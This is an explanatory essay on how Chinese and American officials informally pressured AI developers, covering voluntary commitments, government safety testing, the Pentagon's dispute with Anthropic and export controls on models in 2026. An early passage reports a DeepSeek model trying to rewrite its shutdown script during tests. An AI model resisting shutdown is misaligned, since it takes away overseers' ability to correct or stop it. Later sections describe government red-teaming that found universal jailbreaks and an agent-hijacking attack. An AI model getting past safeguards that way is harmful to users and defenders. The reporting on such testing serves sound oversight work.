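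Neither account mentions an official request, so any claim of pressure here is inferred from the companies' behaviour, which is the weakest grade of evidence. The companies had other reasons to act. MiniMax had seen its model attack its network. About a week before DeepSeek's announcement, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

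It is still plausible that DeepSeek acted in anticipation of what officials wanted. Its policy refers to a risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek also had reason to look responsible in September, when the internet regulator was investigating it on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Ma's article, in a state newspaper, presents the new caution as proof of corporate responsibility. Other developers can infer from it what officials approve of, whether or not anyone asked DeepSeek to be more cautious.

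### Comparing China with the United States

The contest teams complied much more fully than American cryptographers had. After Meyer's letter, Hellman could turn to Stanford's lawyer, and reporters took an interest. Chaitin had no comparable help. Chinese companies can sue government agencies in some cases, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and an unwritten instruction leaves a judge little to examine. The domestic press is also unlikely to report a company's complaint.

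In China, too, informal guidance worked better when people had less to lose by following it. Security teams gave up the prizes and fame of foreign hacking contests, but they could compete at the Tianfu Cup in Chengdu instead. AI companies that needed better chips kept trying to buy them, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia when Huawei's processors failed. Officials kept out Nvidia's H200 only by controlling imports at the border.

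Chinese officials can also turn a request into a rule much more easily than American officials can. Inman asked American researchers for voluntary review in part because Congress would not have passed the law he wanted. A Chinese ministry that wanted flaws reported could write the regulation itself, so the years of informal guidance before it may have been a way to test the policy rather than a substitute for legal power.

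It is hard to take the comparison much further because the two records are so different. Inman and Hellman talked about their quarrel for decades, and the American government released its files. Of the recipients in China named here, only Chaitin publicly confirmed a request, and most of what is known about the guidance on AI comes from anonymous sources speaking to foreign journalists. A company that quietly ignored its instructions would probably not appear in those stories. American policy also pushes Chinese developers in some of the same directions. A company that switches to Huawei chips may be obeying Beijing, or it may fear that Washington will cut off its supply of Nvidia chips.

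## AI from 2019 to March 2026: commitments, testing agreements and contracts

American AI developers were withholding models before any official is known to have asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a version about 8% of the size instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

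OpenAI released the rest of GPT-2 in steps over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A version with 355 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, came out in May. One with 774 million followed in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it had feared, including fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media, and said it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

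MIT Technology Review dates the staged plan to May, when OpenAI revised its stance on withholding the model. By the final stage, other developers had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 can't have protected many people. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains that the company finished the schedule anyway to give later developers a "test case".

After GPT-2, a gated release (one limited to selected users) is not by itself evidence of government pressure. Developers also do not always keep control of a staged release. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, but the model's weights (its trained parameters) leaked 12 days later.

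### The White House commitments of 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for AI. On 21 July, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced promises from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

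The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight promises by AI companies. The companies would test new models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and whether a model could copy itself. To prevent theft of model weights, the companies would restrict access to staff who needed it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. They would also publish reports on each major new model's capabilities and safety test results. None of the promises required a company to withhold a model that did badly in the tests.

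The first version also applied only to models more powerful than any the industry had already released, so a company behind the leaders could keep launching models without having to test them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Officials had announced no penalty for refusing. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. But when the White House announced the commitments, it also said it was preparing an executive order, seeking legislation and drafting guidance on how federal agencies should buy AI. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* also mentioned that governments around the world were considering new laws. A company that refused would have had less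 influence over those rules and might have given Congress a reason to make them stricter. Signing was a small burden by comparison, particularly for companies that already tested their models.

A rule again came shortly after a voluntary promise when the executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced models to give the government their safety test results. The order "built on" the voluntary commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

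The most thorough check on whether the companies kept their word came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. The answers to six of the questions show how much the promises differed:

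| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the listed dangers | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

A company that wants customers has to tell them what its product does, so the top row would probably look the same if the White House had never called anyone in. The promises with little commercial value did much worse. On protecting weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

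These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company might guard its weights but publish nothing about how, because the details would help a thief. Only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did. The scores also don't show whether any company changed its practices because of the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fit the promises better. They recommended that companies report what they had done differently because of a commitment, which the White House had not asked them to do.

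### What government testers do

OpenAI and Anthropic were the two companies that shared information with the government. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, test their models. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), and it planned to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding. They put developers under no legal duty to fix a flaw or hold back a model that worried the testers.

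In September 2025 both companies described how this worked. The American institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had also been testing their models. Much of the work concerned safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The testers looked for jailbreaks, ways of asking that get past these protections, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work for many harmful requests.

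The companies gave the testers far more access than an ordinary attacker would have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists early versions of the company's classifiers, internal documents about how they worked, and models ranging from fully protected to unprotected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could also see a classifier's score for each attempt, so they knew when they were getting closer. OpenAI let the British testers switch off individual safeguards and read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored its models for misuse. It also stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.

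The Americans tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and software for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

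The British work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took longer, running from May to August 2025. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

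Both companies had reason to describe the arrangement favourably, and neither listed any findings it had decided to ignore. But the testers, NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, could have objected if the companies' accounts were wrong, and both instead referred readers to those accounts. Government testing therefore probably changed these products.

Little of this looks like pressure, though. OpenAI would presumably have fixed a flaw that let strangers take over a customer's session no matter who reported it. The testers influenced the product by finding the flaw, which took expertise and unusual access. The agreements may have mattered more to officials as a way for the government to examine models before release, since officials can hardly ask a company to delay a model they do not know about.

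### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

Anthropic depended even more on the government when it wanted to block questions about nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is secret. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, whose staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.

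Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides then built a classifier without exchanging their secrets. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Because the company could not hand over its users' conversations, it wrote hundreds of artificial ones based on examples from the NNSA. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and the two repeated the process.

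In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were dangerous, a much larger share than in real use. If one in 10,000 real conversations about nuclear matters were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would still raise about ten false alarms for every dangerous conversation.

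When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of its real traffic, some people asking about events in the Middle East set off false alarms. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

Anthropic describes the work as a voluntary partnership and mentions no demand from the NNSA. The government still had considerable influence over the result, because it chose which signs of danger to disclose. Without the agency's help, a company could have built a nuclear classifier but would have had to guess what the most worrying questions looked like. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

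### The institute drops "safety" from its name

Loesel (2026) observes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that the binding duty to share safety test results ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order, but OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily continued to let the government test their models.

Instead, officials changed what the institute asked of researchers. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had revised its agreement with members of the institute's research consortium. NIST reportedly removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". All 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments belonged to the consortium, as did many universities. In June the institute's name also lost the word "safety". An update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners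 with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes a broader mission that stressed American leadership in AI standards, national security and innovation.

A scientist who wanted to work with the institute could tell from the revised agreement which subjects would be welcome. How many scientists changed their plans is much less clear. A researcher could also have relabelled the same work, since a study of whether a model helps with hacking can count as safety or as security.

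The tests changed less than the name. CAISI still examined biological and hacking risks. According to OpenAI, CAISI began working with the company on the security of AI agents in July 2025, a month after the renaming. This work fitted the new emphasis on security, but ChatGPT Agent also came out that month, so the testers had a new kind of product to examine. Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and its testers continued to work on biological safeguards.

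### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon was already a customer when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 and Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A federal judge found in the March 2026 *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the Pentagon had apparently not objected to these terms before the dispute. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

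That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, apart from the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, though no law obliged developers to sell on those terms.

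The two sides disagreed more about who should set the limits than about the uses themselves. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by DW said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law had not caught up with the technology. For example, he wrote, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A clause allowing every lawful use would allow this too. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence.

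The Pentagon answered that it could not let a supplier decide how the military used its tools, especially in an emergency. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make military decisions, but Anthropic was not seeking a say over particular operations. Amodei had also told officials that he would help them move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and also to treat its product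 as essential to it.

The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new language came with legal wording that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will" (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

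Hegseth's formal letters, dated 3 March, were much narrower than his post of 27 February. The government's lawyers later told the court that the label kept Anthropic's products out of certain military systems, but that contractors could still use Claude for other work. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, one of the lawyers conceded that the post had no legal effect. Until then, a contractor that used Claude for customer service had to decide whether to believe the post. Many would have found it safer to look for another supplier, so the post could cost Anthropic business even though it had no legal effect.

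### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as the announcements against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes terms that allow use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The department got much of what it wanted, since its own policy helps define the limit. OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen its terms.

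The company would also control how the models were used by running them on its own cloud systems rather than on military devices, keeping its safeguards in place and having staff with security clearances monitor use. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

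If the Pentagon could accept that wording from OpenAI, surveillance cannot have been the only obstacle with Anthropic. The addition may also have been partly a response to customer reaction. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that nearly four times as many people as usual uninstalled ChatGPT in the days after the announcement, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while.

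OpenAI said that it had signed partly to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies. It asked officials to offer its competitors the same terms and told them that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI knew about it, but the article offers no evidence that the threat changed the terms OpenAI accepted.

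### What refusal cost

Anthropic argued in court that the ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). But Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected. An appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited that remark and evidence that the company had gained financially from refusing. Amodei had told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes". A company that sells mainly to the military could not have counted on new customers to replace the lost revenue.

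The courts later divided over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported a ruling for the company in August. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records a September decision that left a separate designation in place.

The Pentagon did not behave as though it feared sabotage. Immediately after taking the measures, it kept negotiating with Anthropic and wrote "we are very close here", as the judge noted in *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026). It also recorded the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the label. Other developers could conclude that the Pentagon might tolerate a private refusal but would punish a public one, which would give them good reason to keep their next disagreement with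 officials quiet.

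## April to July 2026: the restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after the Pentagon's letters labelling it a supply chain risk, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Mythos could find flaws in software that human experts had been checking for decades, and could link several of them into a working attack by itself. Anthropic withheld it from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own software before attackers had tools as good. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more software companies joined after Anthropic had consulted the security agencies.

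### Who could use Mythos

Nobody has reported that officials asked for the original limit, and Fortune (2026) described it as voluntary. At first the White House wanted more access to the model. Its officials met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that both sides were pleased with the conversation.

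Within two weeks the White House was trying to stop Anthropic from giving more organisations access to the model. Anthropic had proposed adding about 70 organisations to Glasswing, for a total of roughly 120. An administration official said on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to concerns about security and computing power. If computing power was short, the shortage would have slowed the expansion whatever officials thought. Anthropic declined to comment, so the public evidence for this request comes from unnamed officials.

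The White House's objection at most delayed the expansion. Within a few weeks Anthropic had shown officials a new list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration had approved it. On 2 June about 150 institutions in 15 countries joined, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business. That was twice as many as the White House had objected to in April.

It was also more than the 111 on the approved list. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic told officials afterwards about some 50 additions. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any ties. The government asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic quickly did. The White House said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that officials had threatened export controls over this customer.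 A source close to Anthropic said the company had needed no threat. Either account is believable, because losing one customer out of 200 cost Anthropic very little.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House had meanwhile been writing rules for models like Mythos, and President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the technology executives due to attend were already flying to Washington. People outside the government also used private telephone calls to put pressure on it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and until recently the president's chief adviser on AI, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. But Anthropic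 and OpenAI had both told officials that they favoured the voluntary review.

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, deals with the release of powerful models. It gave several agencies 60 days, until the start of August, to set up a system with the following parts:

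1. **A classified benchmark.** The agencies were to develop secret tests of how well a model can hack, and choose a score above which it would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified. A developer could ask for a ruling on a model it was still building, but could not work out the answer alone, because the tests were secret.
2. **Early access for the government.** A developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days. Press reports often described this as 30 days before public release. In the order itself, the period comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", and there is no limit on how long the partners then have it to themselves. A company that followed every step could therefore wait much longer than a month to reach the public.
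3. **Joint selection of partners.** The developer and the government would together choose who got the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing about the May draft, warned that this would let officials "pick winners and losers", although they thought the benefits outweighed that cost.
4. **A disclaimer.** Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

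The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing system. It does not forbid them to use other powers, and section 5 expressly preserves whatever authority agencies already had by law. Section 5 also states that the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could still use the export rules against an AI developer without contradicting the order.

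The May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, contained the same disclaimer. The lobbying firm BGR Group compared the two versions and found two notable differences. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former lawyer for Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order only for Trump to sign "practically the same document".

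### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

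Administration officials gave a different account of the preparations. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the new executive order. Officials later complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the order. But the order was only a week old when Fable 5 came out, and the agencies still had 53 days to design the procedure. Anthropic could cooperate with officials in a general way, as it says it did, but there were no specific steps for it to follow yet.

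Two days after the launch, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, mentioned on a call with the White House about another matter that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials about the model that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company.

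On Friday 12 June officials tried informal pressure first. One of them told Axios that they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a single call at 1 p.m., in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an unspecified "national security threat". In both accounts, officials made a request before the order, and Anthropic had not complied when the order arrived. Sources dispute whether the company refused outright. One familiar with the administration's thinking said it had dismissed the problem, while one close to Anthropic said it had asked for details so that it could fix the problem.

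At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately and applied "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

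This was a formal order, and by Anthropic's account it came less than four and a half hours after officials first raised the matter. If officials did make the earlier threat over the South Korean customer, Anthropic would have known from it that they were thinking about export controls, but not that they objected to Fable 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later confirmed to Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was needed.

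### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The letter did not mention American users, but they lost both models by about 10 p.m. that evening. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the two definitions that produced this result. A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a citizen or lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A "deemed export" happens when someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign person there, which the law treats as sending it to that person's home country. Giving a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle access to the models therefore counted as an export to Canada, even if she worked for Anthropic.

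Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities as they logged in, and no AI company had needed to build one before. It could either block everyone or let everyone in and constantly break the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to the use of an AI model over the internet. Whether export law covers such use became the subject of a lawsuit.

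Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials chose a nationality rule because they knew it would force a complete shutdown. They certainly wanted a shutdown that afternoon, since they had asked for one. An official also told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could take a few weeks. That is a reason to keep the model from everybody, and it has little to do with nationality.

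### What officials had seen

The legal ground Lutnick cited for the letter was a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He did not explain how Fable 5 had created that risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of one narrow way round the safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

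Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, but if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's report did not show that.

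Most outside experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had given the Amazon report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that more than 80 security executives and specialists asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the restrictions. They had a professional interest in the outcome because they use such models to find flaws in their companies' software, but they were also the people best able to judge the report.

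The administration may have had other evidence. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and he named CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as the body that does such work. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since officials might want even stronger protection for a model that can break into banks. But developers could not have learned from them how strong safeguards needed to be.

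The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, because the growing list of Mythos users had damaged its trust in Anthropic. By that account, Amazon's call prompted the letter but was not its main cause. Gizmodo noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post* and that the story relied on anonymous sources. Transformer suspected a third motive, dislike of a company that had already defied the Pentagon. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the letter.

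### Eighteen days of private talks

The next morning Anthropic had no published criteria to meet, though it could apply for licences and call several officials. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, spoke on Saturday to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Technical staff flew to Washington and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday.

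Press accounts said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which most specialists consider impossible with current methods. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough instead, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A company can't test its software against that standard, but its senior staff can meet with officials to try to reassure them.

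On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause before issuing the order, whether other models had the same abilities, what criteria Anthropic had to meet, and who would decide whether it had met them. They requested answers by 26 June.

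On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it allowed Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Everybody else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed off the market. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's dealings with the government had "yielded significant progress", and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

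Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government knew the names of all the organisations that would use Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for anyone with an account. The list of organisations also gave officials control over who joined Glasswing, which they had wanted since April.

A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as stating that a licence was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a classifier to block the reported bypass and had promised the government earlier access to future models. This resembles the pattern Pollack described, in which officials impose a formal penalty and then bargain informally over its removal, although Anthropic's offers at least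 concerned the danger that officials had cited.

### The request on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials since about late May, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. After Anthropic's shutdown, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Cairncross runs, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launching it. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

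Altman told his staff about the plan on Wednesday 24 June. In a memo the next day, which The Information obtained, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

Lutnick also spoke to Altman that week. According to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI had already told senior officials about its limited release when Lutnick called to warn the company against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Axios reported separately that the two men had talked on the Wednesday and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios's version sounds more like coordination than a warning. Neither account includes a threat of export controls, but Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic only 12 days earlier,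 so Altman would have known they were possible without being told.

OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June, a few hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. About 20 companies got access. The restriction covered all three sizes of the model, including the middle one, Terra, which OpenAI described as roughly comparable to GPT-5.5, a model the public could already use.

Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing the 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that OpenAI sent a list. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company says that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. Altman used the word "approving" in a memo to his staff. The memo is probably the best guide, since he wrote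 it for people who had to know which customers they could serve.

OpenAI did not name the approved companies, so outsiders could not tell what they had in common. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one at a time. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

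CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI announced that night that it would launch GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and the model became generally available that day. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman went on television the same day and described his dealings with Lutnick and Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth".

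### "Required or granted"

OpenAI had complied but objected publicly. It wrote on 26 June that it did not want this sort of review to become "the long-term default", because the process kept good tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders. It called the preview a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable procedure under the executive order.

In a statement added to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, a White House official disputed that the government had given the model a "green light" and said no government permission was "required or granted". The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that all the tests and meetings were voluntary. The official also cited the disclaimer in the June order as a bar on mandatory licensing.

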